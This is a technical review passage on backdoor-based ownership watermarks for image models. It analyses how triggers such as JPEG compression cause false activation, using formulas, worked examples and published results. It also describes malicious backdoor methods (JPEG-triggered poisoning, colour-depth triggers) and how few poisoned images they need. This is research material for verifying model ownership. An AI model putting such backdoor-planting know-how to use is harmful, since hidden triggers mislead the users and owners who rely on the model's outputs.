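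Feng and colleagues explain the pattern by the distance between features. Images with the training trigger form a cluster in the model's feature space. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the target class over the next-best class at the centre of the cluster, and suppose no class score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. At distance $d$ from the centre, the target score can have fallen by at most $Ld$ and a rival score can have risen by at most $Ld$. The model must therefore still give the target label whenever

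$$d<\frac{\gamma}{2L}.$$

For example, with $\gamma=6$ and $L=1$, every image within three units of the centre gets the target label, even if it contains nothing that looks like the trigger.

For a watermark, this implies a trade-off. A large region around the cluster helps keep blurred or compressed watermark samples inside it, but it can also take in untriggered images with similar features. Training on processed untriggered images with their correct labels pushes the boundary back from ordinary images without necessarily shrinking the region around processed watermark samples. If an operation makes the features of processed watermark samples and untriggered images overlap, the watermark will lose some persistence or cause some false activation.

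An ordinary watermark may respond to fewer unseen triggers than the attack by Feng and colleagues, who designed their training trigger to generalise. Most earlier attacks in their comparison lost more of their effect when the trigger changed. Feng and colleagues also did not train on near misses with correct labels, so their results do not show how much such images would have narrowed the response. The results do show that a 99.5% success rate with the intended trigger is little guide to what else would activate the backdoor.

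### Near misses among models

Training against near misses can also reduce false ownership matches, but the near misses then have to be models rather than images. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its method, GuardVLA, hides the same six-bit message in every camera image used to train the owner's model. A separate detector later checks whether a suspect model was trained on images with that message.

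To train the detector, the researchers prepare two more models. One trains on unmarked images, and the other, which they call the noise model, trains on images with random messages other than the owner's. The detector has to accept the owner's model and reject both of these. Part of its loss compares the features that it extracts from the unmarked model ($v_c$), the noise model ($v_r$) and the watermarked model ($v_w$):

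$$L_{\text{tri}}=\max\big(d(v_c,v_r)-d(v_c,v_w)+0.5,\;0\big).$$

The loss is zero once the watermarked model is at least 0.5 farther from the unmarked model than the noise model is. Training with this loss groups the noise model, which has the wrong messages, with the unmarked model, which has none. Training the detector only against the unmarked model could have taught it to accept any hidden message, including another owner's.

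Across three robot models, the detector's average confidence that it had found the watermark was at least 99.7% for watermarked models and at most 0.6% for the other two kinds. A detector can fail despite such training. In an ablation, a simpler version's confidence was only 0.02% for the noise model but 98% for an unmarked model from another source, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The full version's confidence for that unmarked model was 0.01%. The ablation compares detector designs, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the noise model.

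Sun and colleagues' method requires replacing components inside the suspect model, which an owner cannot do through an ordinary prediction service. An owner who can see only class labels can still test their watermark samples on models that carry other watermarks and on unmarked models.

### Making accidental activation harmless

Some images naturally contain the patterns that owners use as triggers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StealthMark* that medical scans often have black edges, printed text or coloured patches. With their method, such patterns may still activate the watermark, but the response is harmless.

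It protects segmentation models, which mark the pixels of a scan that belong to an organ or tumour. Such a model first assigns each pixel a probability, then marks the pixels above a threshold. The researchers train the model to raise the probability of background pixels slightly when the trigger is present. With $p_j$ the probability at pixel $j$ and $B$ the set of background pixels, they add this term to the usual loss:

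$$\frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}(p_j-\delta)^2,\qquad \delta=0.05.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. If the threshold is 0.5, a background pixel with a probability of 0.05 is still background, and the final outline is the same with or without the trigger. A simple classifier trained on the probability maps detects the difference and provides the evidence of ownership.

The benefit for users was large in some tests. On photographs of the retina, a conventional backdoor with a patch as its trigger lowered the score of SAM, a widely used segmentation model, from 60.73 to 48.31, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. The harmless version lowered it only to 60.33.

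The ownership test was still less reliable on images that naturally contain patterns resembling the trigger. With SAM, the black-edge trigger had a success rate of 99.80% on heart scans but only 76.74% on colonoscopy images, many of which already have black edges. With another model, Trans-UNet, success rates on colonoscopy images were only 50% to 61% across all four types of trigger. The researchers attribute the lower rates on this dataset to the existing patterns.

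The method also requires access to the probabilities, so the watermark cannot be detected if a service returns only the final outline. If a classifier returns only a class label, its watermark has to change that label to be detectable, so this method cannot make its false activations harmless.

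## A compression-based trigger and ordinary JPEG files

Training on correctly labelled images that resemble watermark samples can stop a model from treating blur or black edges as its trigger, but only if those images differ from watermark samples in some way. ComMark's trigger is a mild JPEG-style compression, and phones, cameras and websites routinely save photographs as JPEG files, so an ordinary photograph may already contain the trigger.

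### How ComMark makes a watermark sample

Yang and colleagues first convert an image's red, green and blue values into a brightness channel, $Y$, and two colour channels, $Cb$ and $Cr$. The usual JPEG conversion is

$$Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B,\qquad Cb=128+0.564(B-Y),\qquad Cr=128+0.713(R-Y).$$

People notice errors in brightness more than errors in colour, so the separation allows stronger compression of colour.

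They then resize the image to a square whose side is a multiple of eight pixels, cut each channel into blocks of eight by eight pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform to each block. This describes the block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered. If $f(i,j)$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the strength of pattern $(u,v)$ is

$$F(u,v)=\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} f(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

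with $\alpha(0)=\sqrt{1/8}$ and $\alpha(u)=1/2$ for every other $u$. Larger values of $u$ and $v$ mean finer detail. The transform itself loses nothing, since 64 coefficients are enough to reconstruct 64 pixels.

The loss comes from rounding each coefficient to a multiple of an entry in a table $Q$:

$$F_q(u,v)=Q(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right).$$

Brightness has one table and the two colour channels share another. Both come from standard JPEG tables $Q_S$, scaled by a quality factor $q$ between 0 and 100:

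$$Q=\begin{cases}\dfrac{50}{q}\,Q_S & q\le 50,\\[2mm] \dfrac{200-2q}{100}\,Q_S & q>50.\end{cases}$$

Finally, the inverse transform turns the rounded coefficients back into pixels:

$$f_q(i,j)=\sum_{u=0}^{7}\sum_{v=0}^{7}\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\,F_q(u,v)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16}.$$

The software reassembles the blocks and converts the image back to red, green and blue. The owner gives the result the target label.

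### One block at quality 90

Yang and colleagues use a quality factor of 90, which divides every table entry by five. The standard brightness table in FFmpeg's *jpegquanttables.c* has entries from 10 to 121, so at quality 90 they range from 2 to 24.2. Most of the large entries apply to fine detail.

An example block rises in brightness from 100 on the left to 128 on the right in steps of 4, with a faint checkerboard added that alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 1. Its rows alternate between 101 103 109 111 117 119 125 127 and 99 105 107 113 115 121 123 129. The table shows the block's main coefficients.

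| Pattern $(u,v)$ | What it describes | Coefficient | Step | Coefficient ÷ step | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Average brightness | 912 | 3.2 | 285 | 912 |
| (0,1) | Gradual change from left to right | −72.9 | 2.2 | −33.1 | −72.6 |
| (0,3) | Correction to the gradual change | −7.6 | 3.2 | −2.4 | −6.4 |
| (7,7) | Finest checkerboard | 6.6 | 19.8 | 0.33 | 0 |

All the other coefficients are zero or small enough to round to zero. After the inverse transform and rounding to whole grey levels, every row is 100 104 108 112 116 120 124 128, which is the gradient without the checkerboard.

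A slightly stronger checkerboard, of 2 grey levels, would have a (7,7) coefficient of 13.1. Compression would round this up to 19.8, strengthening the pattern. The trigger therefore involves more than missing detail. Compression also leaves the remaining coefficients at or near multiples of known steps, and a model could learn to recognise that regularity.

### Why choose compression as a trigger?

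Yang and colleagues wanted a trigger that covers the whole image, because cropping can remove a small patch. They also wanted one that a suspect would not see. They measured visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the average squared change in pixel value. On CIFAR-10, compression at quality 90 gave 42.85 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.8 grey levels out of 255. Adding text gave 26.48 decibels, or about 12 grey levels. The figures for ComMark on the other three datasets were also close to 43.

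Two standard outlier detectors flagged none of ComMark's watermark samples, but on CIFAR-10 they flagged 10% and 13% of ordinary images. If watermark samples were indistinguishable from ordinary images, the detectors should have flagged a similar share of them. A suspect might notice a long run of queries without a single outlier.

Third, when Yang and colleagues lowered the quality factor, ordinary accuracy, watermark success, resistance to preprocessing and false activation did not change significantly. They infer that the model learns compression as a behaviour rather than particular pixel changes.

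This is weak evidence for such a general response. It shows that training works at several quality settings, but each model could have learned the traces of its own setting. A direct test would be to train one model at quality 90 and then give it images compressed at 75 or 50.

### The overlap with ordinary JPEG

The lossy part of ComMark's trigger is JPEG compression. It follows the sequence prescribed by the JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993), which transforms blocks, divides by table entries, rounds, multiplies back and inverts the transform. An ordinary encoder also packs the rounded numbers into a file, but that step is lossless. The scaling rule is also common, and TorchJPEG, a research library, uses the same one at quality 90.

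Real encoders still differ slightly from ComMark's version. They round the table entries to whole numbers, as the documentation of the image library pixo shows, so the steps 3.2, 2.2 and 19.8 in the worked block become 3, 2 and 20. With these steps and JPEG's usual subtraction of 128 from each pixel, every row becomes 100 104 109 113 116 120 124 128. This differs from ComMark's result by one grey level in two of the eight columns, and the checkerboard is gone in both.

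Many encoders also store colour at half resolution. ISO/IEC presents the standard tables only as examples, so a camera or editing program may use others. JPEG files therefore vary, but a picture that is already the size of the model's input and saved at quality 90 with common software will give the model an input much like a watermark sample.

If ordinary JPEG compression produces the same image as ComMark's trigger, negative examples cannot prevent false activation, because a model cannot produce different outputs for identical images. The false activation rate on such JPEG files would then equal the watermark success rate, which was 100% on CIFAR-10.

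If the owner nevertheless added JPEG at quality 90 as an eleventh simulated operation, each epoch on CIFAR-10 would include about 200 compressed cats labelled "cat" and at least 500 labelled with the target. The model could not separate the two groups, so at best it would give the target label a probability of about 70% for all of them, and every compressed cat would activate the watermark. If the owner added enough extra copies labelled "cat" to outnumber those labelled with the target, the watermark would fail on cats.

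Yang and colleagues test false activation with JPEG2000, WebP and the other simulated operations, but they report no rate for ordinary JPEG files. Their uniqueness test compares images made with "our JPEG Compression" to images made with six other operations. Their compression activated the watermark more than 99% of the time, and they count the test as a success because no other operation exceeded 18.99%. But training had applied all six to untriggered images with correct labels, so their rates should be low. These low rates do not show that the model responds only to the owner's compression.

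The overlap also makes it easy for an adversary to dispute ownership, because saving an image as a JPEG is one of the first operations they would try. An owner who had registered the trigger beforehand could still show an earlier claim.

### Backdoors that respond to saved files

Studies of malicious backdoors provide the missing kind of test, although on other models. Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, deliberately made a classifier respond to any JPEG compression. They trained the compression tables together with the classifier, using the loss

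$$L=\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(B(x)),y_t\big),$$

where $B$ is compression with the current tables. A smooth approximation replaced rounding so that training could adjust the tables, whose entries had to stay between 2 and 15.

The researchers then compressed ordinary test images with standard JPEG at quality settings from 10 to 90. The backdoor's success rate was over 97.5% at quality 90 and above 99% at the other settings, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary users could activate the backdoor by accident.

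JPEG2000, palette reduction and added noise did not activate the backdoor. Within each dataset, all three operations had exactly the same activation rate, such as 9.84% for handwritten digits. This is probably the share of images that the model assigns to the target class anyway.

One of their ablations comes close to ComMark's setting. They trained on traffic signs with the quantization tables fixed at the standard ones for quality 90. The backdoor had a 99.99% success rate on images compressed with those tables, but responded much less reliably to ordinary JPEGs saved at other settings. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the artifacts of one compression setting rather than those of JPEG compression in general. This counts against Yang and colleagues' inference from their own quality settings. It would also mean fewer accidental activations by files saved at quality 50 or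 75, though not by files saved at 90.

In *Everyone Can Attack*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), a different group from ComMark's, found a broader response. Their trigger is the result of saving an image as a JPEG with default settings, equivalent to quality 75. Applying it to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images was enough for a 100% success rate with 96% ordinary accuracy. At quality 30, about 50 images were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. They also trained models on one format and tested them with another.

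| Dataset | Trained with JPEG, tested with WebP | Trained with WebP, tested with JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41% | 92% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 42% | 86% |

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to WebP leaving fainter traces than JPEG, so a model that has learned to detect WebP's traces also responds to JPEG's stronger ones. By the same reasoning, a watermark trained at quality 90 might respond to any lower-quality JPEG, but Duan and colleagues found the opposite with fixed tables.

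The training data may explain the disagreement. Duan and colleagues' loss includes every image both with and without compression, which could teach the model a narrow boundary around one set of tables. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues compressed only a few per cent of the images. ComMark's model also trains on few compressed images, but it sees correctly labelled WebP and JPEG2000 images as well, which should narrow its response. Its behaviour on lower-quality JPEG files is therefore hard to predict.

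Reducing colour depth can serve as a trigger as well. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce each colour channel from $m=8$ bits to $d=5$:

$$T(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\!\left(\dfrac{x}{2^m-1}\,(2^d-1)\right)}{2^d-1}\,(2^m-1).$$

Five bits give 32 levels about 8 apart, so rounding changes no pixel value by more than about 4. Dithering then spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours to hide banding. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 99.91% and ordinary accuracy was 94.54%, against 94.88% without the backdoor. The attack still worked with six bits but weakened with seven, where the levels are only 2 apart.

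Wang and colleagues did include negative examples in training, using adversarial examples that push the model towards the target label to teach it to ignore such changes. None of these were images with reduced colour depth, and the researchers report no activation rate for ordinary images of that kind. Some small cameras and displays use 16-bit colour, with five bits each for red and blue and six for green, so accidental activation is conceivable here too.

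### Does resizing remove the trigger?

Most photographs are much larger than a classifier's input, so the server decodes the JPEG file and then shrinks the image. ComMark shrinks the image before compressing it. The order matters because heavy shrinking discards the fine detail where compression leaves most of its traces.

Given the table, rounding at quality 90 can change a block's (0,0) coefficient by at most 1.6, and so its average brightness by at most 0.2 grey levels. If the server shrinks the photograph to an eighth of its width by averaging, each new pixel is roughly the average of one old block, so the compressed and uncompressed versions differ by at most one grey level per pixel after rounding. The eight-pixel grid also shrinks to a single pixel. This arithmetic suggests that an ordinary photograph several thousand pixels across would lose the trigger before it reaches the model,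 though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

Existing experiments offer some indirect evidence that earlier JPEG compression does not activate the backdoor. CelebA's photographs are already JPEG files, which researchers usually shrink to 64 by 64 pixels. The model of Yang, Nguyen and colleagues classified 80% of them correctly, about as many as a model without a backdoor. If the earlier compression had activated the backdoor, nearly all of the faces would have received the target label. The model of Duan and colleagues classified 78.60% of CelebA correctly, compared with 79.14% without the backdoor.

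This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the models had trained on thousands of such photographs with correct labels, so they had learned to classify images with that processing history normally. Second, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether they added the trigger before or after shrinking the images. If they compressed the full-size files, their 100% success rate would mean that traces of a second compression can survive shrinking.

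ComMark's training makes mild resizing less likely to prevent an ordinary JPEG file from activating the watermark. The training simulates ten operations, including scaling, cropping and rotation, and watermark samples keep the target label after each one. The owner thus trains the model to respond to images that have been compressed and then scaled. A customer's JPEG file is also such an image if the server scales it slightly, within the trained range.

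The risk of false activation is therefore probably highest for thumbnails and other small files that need little or no resizing. It is also high when a phone app shrinks and then compresses a photograph before uploading it, since ComMark also resizes images before compressing them.

### Keeping the trigger distinct from compression

Duan and colleagues suggest making the backdoor respond only to images that contain a secret trigger and have been JPEG-compressed, and they report that this works. Ordinary JPEG files lack the secret trigger, so training can include them with correct labels. For a watermark, the secret trigger would again have to survive any processing on the suspect's server.

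They also tried to limit accidental activation by changing the permitted range of table entries. The results table shows average success rates on traffic signs over JPEG quality settings from 10 to 90.

| Range of table entries | Attacker's images after JPEG | Ordinary images after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 15 | 99.70% | 99.67% |
| 2 to 45 | 99.67% | 84.63% |
| 2 to 75 | 99.95% | 82.03% |
| 5 to 15 | 34.03% | 33.37% |

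Allowing larger entries made the attacker's compression somewhat easier to tell from ordinary JPEG without weakening the trigger. More than four in five ordinary files still activated the backdoor. Raising the smallest entry reduced accidental activation much further, but the attacker's own images then failed to activate the backdoor almost as often as ordinary files did.

A more promising design hides the trigger in how compression varies across the image. In their 2026 study of lossy compression, Li, Chen and Chen first tested the two JPEG-based attacks above by putting ordinary and triggered images through the same codec before training. The attacks' success rates fell to between 23% and 31%, because compression no longer distinguished the two groups.

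Their alternative uses region-of-interest coding, a feature of some codecs that preserves more detail in chosen parts of an image. Images with the trigger have a checkerboard of higher- and lower-quality regions, while ordinary images have uniform quality. On CIFAR-10 with JPEG2000, the success rate was 99.56%. The model classified 92.93% of ordinary compressed images correctly, so the false activation rate was at most 7.07%.

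This trigger also partly survived a second compression. On traffic signs, the success rate after JPEG recompression at quality 90 was about 97% for both a coarse and a fine checkerboard. It fell to 95.65% for the coarse pattern and 88.87% for the fine one at quality 75, and to 79.59% and 73.27% at quality 50. But the coarse pattern was easier to detect. A simple detector trained on its frequency pattern had a balanced accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 71.0% for the fine one and 50% for guessing.

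## Measured persistence and false activation

To measure what simulated preprocessing contributes, Yang and colleagues trained ComMark on each of four datasets, both with and without the loss on processed copies. They then applied each of the ten simulated operations to test images. They measured the watermark success rate on images with the trigger, and on images without it they measured how often the operation alone produced the target label, which they call false triggering. Every figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

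In the CIFAR-10 table, each arrow goes from the result of training without processed copies to the result of training with them. The last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between the final rate for untriggered images and 9.48%, the rate at which an unmarked model gave the target label.

| Operation | Watermark success rate | Untriggered images given the target label | Final excess over 9.48% |
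|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 98.72% → 99.88% | 17.26% → 10.33% | 0.85 |
| Rotation | 99.23% → 99.98% | 12.98% → 9.71% | 0.23 |
| Scaling | 98.32% → 99.99% | 13.35% → 10.09% | 0.61 |
| Brightness change | 92.68% → 100% | 15.97% → 9.70% | 0.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.83% → 100% | 29.91% → 9.67% | 0.19 |
| Gaussian blur | 83.19% → 98.77% | 15.74% → 10.33% | 0.85 |
| Rounding of pixel values | 100% → 100% | 34.94% → 16.49% | 7.01 |
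| Palette reduction | 99.91% → 100% | 16.23% → 9.81% | 0.33 |
| JPEG2000 | 82.59% → 95.30% | 34.98% → 14.50% | 5.02 |
| WebP | 55.79% → 88.56% | 27.96% → 18.99% | 9.51 |

The watermark already survived most operations without simulated preprocessing, so persistence improved greatly only for WebP, blur and JPEG2000, with a smaller gain for brightness. The false activation rate fell under all ten operations. A test of persistence alone would have missed the benefit of simulating noise, because the success rate under noise was already 99.83% without it. But without it, the model also gave the target label to three in ten noisy images that had no trigger.

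### Reading the rates against chance

About a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, which accounts for most of the 9.67% rate for noisy images. This rate is 0.19 percentage points above the unmarked model's, a difference of 19 images out of 10,000. For WebP, the difference is 9.51 points, or about 950 images, down from about 1,850 without simulation.

These rates therefore differ from false activation in the strict sense, which counts only images of other classes. Suppose a test set has $C$ equally common classes. Let $a$ be the share of target-class images that get the target label and $f$ the share of all other images that get it. The overall rate is

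$$r=\frac{a}{C}+\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)f .$$

If a watermarked and an unmarked model recognise the target class equally well, the first term is the same for both, and the difference in false activation is

$$f-f_0=\frac{C}{C-1}\,(r-r_0),$$

where $f_0$ and $r_0$ belong to the unmarked model. For WebP on CIFAR-10 this gives 9.51 × 10/9, or 10.6 points. Even after training with simulated WebP, about one WebP image in ten from the other nine classes gets the target label because of the watermark.

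The 9.48% baseline is only approximate, because Yang and colleagues measured it on images with ComMark's mild compression and report no rates for unmarked models on noisy, blurred or WebP images. Part of the excess might therefore be unrelated to the watermark.

CIFAR-100 has a much lower baseline of 1.03%. The model gave the target label to 22.31% of noisy images without simulation and 1.14% with it, again close to chance. The WebP rate fell from 26.49% to 8.13%. This is less than half the CIFAR-10 rate but eight times chance, compared with only twice chance for CIFAR-10. The excess over chance, 7.1 points for CIFAR-100 and 9.5 for CIFAR-10, better indicates how many users would get a wrong answer. Under blur, the final rate was 0.88%, slightly below the baseline, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

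When there are very few classes, chance can account for much of a high success rate. Yang and colleagues also adapted their scheme to a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An unmarked model gave the target label to 48.80% of the watermark samples. After a thief trained a new model on the watermarked model's answers, the success rate was 72.70%, about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

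### Differences between the datasets

Simulated preprocessing lowered the rate for untriggered images in all 40 comparisons, which covered ten operations on each of four datasets, and never lowered the watermark success rate. The table gives simple averages over the ten operations.

| Dataset | Unmarked model | Average success rate | Average rate for untriggered images | Final excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
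| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.32% | 97.9% → 99.5% | 19.7% → 9.5% | 7.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.48% | 91.0% → 98.2% | 21.9% → 12.0% | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.03% | 94.1% → 99.1% | 10.7% → 2.8% | 1.8 points |
| VGGFace (faces) | 0.96% | 94.5% → 98.7% | 13.5% → 4.9% | 3.9 points |

The watermark is most persistent on traffic signs, but false activation also remains furthest above chance there. Training brought the false activation rates for noise, brightness changes and palette reduction almost down to chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but all three stayed above 12% on traffic signs, about ten points too high. Either the watermark still responds to these operations, or an unmarked model also tends to classify altered photographs as the target sign. Testing an unmarked model on the same images would show which explanation is right.

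Yang and colleagues do not report the spread across the five seeds. The overall effect is still convincing, because a drop from 29.91% to 9.67% is far too large to be due to chance and all 40 comparisons show a change in the same direction. Small differences between operations are less certain.

### Where persistence and false activation can still conflict

In these results, making the watermark persist did not conflict with preventing false activation, since the same processed copies served both goals. A conflict is most likely when an operation resembles the trigger. ComMark's trigger rounds the coefficients of an image, and on CIFAR-10 the three operations that still cause false activation well above chance are WebP, JPEG2000 and rounding of pixel values. The other seven are all within one point of chance. WebP also has the lowest watermark success rate of the ten, so training did not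 fully separate triggered and untriggered WebP images in either direction. An owner could train on more untriggered WebP copies to reduce false activation, but some watermark samples look much like them after compression and would probably lose the target label too. Ordinary JPEG files saved at the trigger's own quality setting resemble watermark samples even more closely.

Rounding of pixel values is different because its success rate is 100% with and without simulation. Simulation more than halved false activation without reducing persistence, so the remaining seven points of false activation may not be necessary for the watermark to work. Training on more untriggered copies with rounded pixel values might remove them, though nobody has tested this on ComMark.

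Simulated preprocessing may also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. ComMark's watermarked models classified 1.67 percentage points fewer images correctly than unmarked models on CIFAR-10, 1.53 on traffic signs, 1.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on faces. These losses reflect the combined effect of mislabeling a tenth of the training images, teaching the model the trigger, and training partly on distorted images. On CIFAR-10, ComMark's accuracy of 88.12% ranked fourth among the seven schemes compared, which ranged from 87.70% to 88.89%. Simulated preprocessing therefore did not make ComMark unusually inaccurate for a watermarking scheme, but differences between the schemes' triggers could hide a small effect.

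The share of watermark samples involves a more clearly measured trade-off. Raising it made the watermark more persistent and had little effect on false activation, but lowered ordinary accuracy, so Yang and colleagues settled on 10% as a compromise. The loss of accuracy probably comes mainly from the unprocessed images, since going from 10% to 20% on CIFAR-10 would give 5,000 more of them the target label instead of their own. Changing the strength of the trigger's compression involved no such trade-off.

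### Effects that the comparison does not separate

Yang and colleagues added processed copies of both the watermark samples and the untriggered images, or of neither. Two more versions would show what each contributes. Processing only the watermark samples should help persistence, but the operations themselves could become triggers. Processing only the untriggered images should reduce false activation, but the model might learn that a blurred image never has the target label unless it shows the target class, and the watermark could then fail under blur. Without these versions, the benefit of processing untriggered images is supported only by the reasoning about labels and by similar results from other backdoors.

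The version with processed copies also got more training, with 50% more parameter updates if half the images are copied. Some of the gain in persistence could come from this extra training on the trigger. Extra training on unprocessed images less plausibly explains the fall in false activation, because those images contain no examples of noise or WebP compression for the model to learn to reject. A control with 25,000 unprocessed duplicates per epoch would separate the effect of preprocessing from that of extra training.

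The researchers used only one value of $p$, the share of images processed in each epoch. Processing a tenth of the images might be enough, or processing all of them might remove most of the remaining excess for WebP. They also report only one result for each operation in the ablation, which doesn't show how the two rates change as blur or compression gets stronger.

The ablation does not include ordinary accuracy for the version trained without processed copies, so the effect of this loss term alone on accuracy is unknown. The term could even raise accuracy, since training on altered images is a common way to make classifiers more reliable. The ablation also omits both versions' accuracy on processed images. This matters to a user who uploads a WebP file, because a model that outputs the target label less often may still give the wrong class.

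### How often unmarked models match a trigger set

*DeepTracer*, a watermarking paper from the lead researcher of ComMark, compares ten trigger sets on unmarked models. On CIFAR-10, the models assigned pictures from an unrelated domain their target label 18.56% of the time. The rate was between 9% and 10% for abstract pictures, added noise and a small patch, 6.39% for added text, and about 2% for samples that combine parts of two ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, no set exceeded 1.75%.

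*DeepTracer*'s own samples never matched on any of the datasets. Each sample combines four shrunken images from different classes. The target label is the class that an unmarked model is least likely to assign to such samples, and any sample that the model still assigns to that class is discarded. On CIFAR-10 the match rate was only 0.07% before this filtering, so the low rate came mostly from the choice of samples and target label. The filtering guarantees a rate of zero on the model used for it, but an independent developer's model could classify the samples differently.

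Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, chose the trigger's position with the same goal. One of their triggers has 64 pixels whose colours encode the owner's message. Their algorithm starts with many random arrangements, combines them into new ones, and keeps an arrangement if an unmarked model classifies more of the altered images correctly. The pixels moved towards the edges, away from the objects in the pictures. Compared with random positions, the evolved positions reduced the match rate on unmarked CIFAR-10 models by up to a factor of ten. On five newly trained networks of a different design, the rate was 1.15% (95% confidence interval ±0.06 points).

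The rate is far below 10% partly because the researchers never give watermark samples their true labels, so an unmarked model that recognises the object cannot match the assigned label. Their unmarked ResNet-18 misclassified 5.87% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a randomly chosen wrong label would match 0.65% of the time, not far below the 1.08% they measured for this trigger on the same model.

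Guo and Potkonjak describe a trade-off in the strength of the trigger. A conspicuous pattern can change the answers of unmarked models, while a faint one is easy to remove by further training. In their tests, further training on 1,000 images lowered the success rate of an earlier, imperceptible colour-coded trigger by 73.97 percentage points, but lowered that of their own, stronger version by only 0.29 points. They positioned the pattern carefully, which let them make it strong without causing many false matches. But they assume that nothing alters an image on its way from the owner to the model, and a server that crops its inputs would remove pixels at the edge first.

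Naturally occurring patterns can also activate a watermark. In their work on medical scans, Yu and colleagues counted how often colonoscopy images without a trigger activated the watermark and concluded that the problem was real and significant. However, the rates they give for the SAM model are only 0.0012% for text and 0.0073% for a patch. The first would mean one activation in about 83,000 images, far more than a typical colonoscopy test set contains, so the figures may be fractions rather than percentages.

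### Setting a threshold from unmarked models

Lukas and colleagues set the thresholds for their ownership tests by measuring unmarked models. For each scheme, they generated 100 random keys, each with 100 watermark samples or message bits, and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal distribution to the numbers of matches and chose the threshold that an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time.

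For the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, which have random labels, simple arithmetic predicts nearly the same result. With a chance rate $c$ and $n$ samples, the 5% threshold is about

$$c+1.645\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}} .$$

For ten classes and 100 samples, this is 14.9%, compared with the 15.04% that Lukas and colleagues obtained. For ImageNet's thousand classes, it is 0.62%, compared with their 0.66%.

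The noise trigger's threshold on CIFAR-10 was 48.67%, when one class in ten would suggest about 15%, and this exception shows why thresholds should be measured. Lukas and colleagues used "cat" and "dog" as the source and target classes, which classifiers often confuse. That confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pair with a white square as the trigger needed a threshold of only 7.17%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.0 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which leaves little of the picture visible. Unmarked models probably gave many of these images the same few labels, including the target. The published threshold is also the highest across the settings Lukas and colleagues tried.

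An error rate of 5% is reasonable for comparing schemes but high for making an accusation. An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated services would wrongly flag about 50. Thirty models are too few to confirm a much lower rate directly. Even if none were flagged, the true rate could be almost 10% at 95% confidence, so a stricter threshold has to rely on a probability model.

When every watermark sample has its own random label, that model is the binomial distribution. Poursiami and colleagues used it to set exact thresholds for 50 queries. With ten classes, an error rate below 1% requires 11 matches, and one below 0.1% requires 14. The thresholds are 7 and 8 with 26 classes, and 16 and 18 with six classes.

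A lower chance rate makes a test much stronger, because the probabilities multiply across queries. In Guo and Potkonjak's example, a test requires at least 15 matches out of 20. Halving the chance rate, as they did for a logo trigger, makes an accidental pass more than 25,000 times less likely.

### A test with 100 queries

Suppose an owner sends 100 CIFAR-10 images to a suspect service and counts the target labels. If an unmarked model gives the target label with probability $c$ and the answers are independent, the probability of at least $m$ hits is

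$$\Pr(X\ge m)=\sum_{j=m}^{100}\binom{100}{j}c^{\,j}(1-c)^{100-j}.$$

With $c=0.1$, the expected number of hits is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. A threshold of 16 hits gives an error rate of 4.0%, a threshold of 19 gives 0.46%, and a threshold of 21 gives 0.08%. At 25 hits, the error rate is 0.0013%, or about one in 76,000.

The table covers the case where the service converts every image to WebP before classifying it. It uses the rates from the ablation and a threshold of 25. The rate for the unmarked model is the 10% chance rate, on the assumption that WebP doesn't change it.

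| Images and model | Expected hits | Standard deviation | Probability of at least 25 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any images, unmarked model | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0013% |
| Watermark samples, trained without simulation | 55.8 | 5.0 | Almost 100% |
| Watermark samples, trained with simulation | 88.6 | 3.2 | Almost 100% |
| Untriggered images, trained without simulation | 28.0 | 4.5 | 78% |
| Untriggered images, trained with simulation | 19.0 | 3.9 | 8% |

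The owner could identify either copy, so the gain in persistence from 56% to 89% makes no difference to this decision. WebP nearly halves the success rate of the version trained without simulation, but 56 hits are still more than twice the threshold.

The fall in false activation matters because an adversary could convert a hundred ordinary, untriggered photographs to WebP and present them as their own watermark samples. The adversary would pass the test about four times in five without simulation, and about one time in twelve with it.

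More queries reduce sampling variation but do not lower a high rate of false activation. With 1,000 queries and a threshold of 250 hits, untriggered images would pass 98% of tests on the model trained without simulation and about two in a million on the model trained with it.

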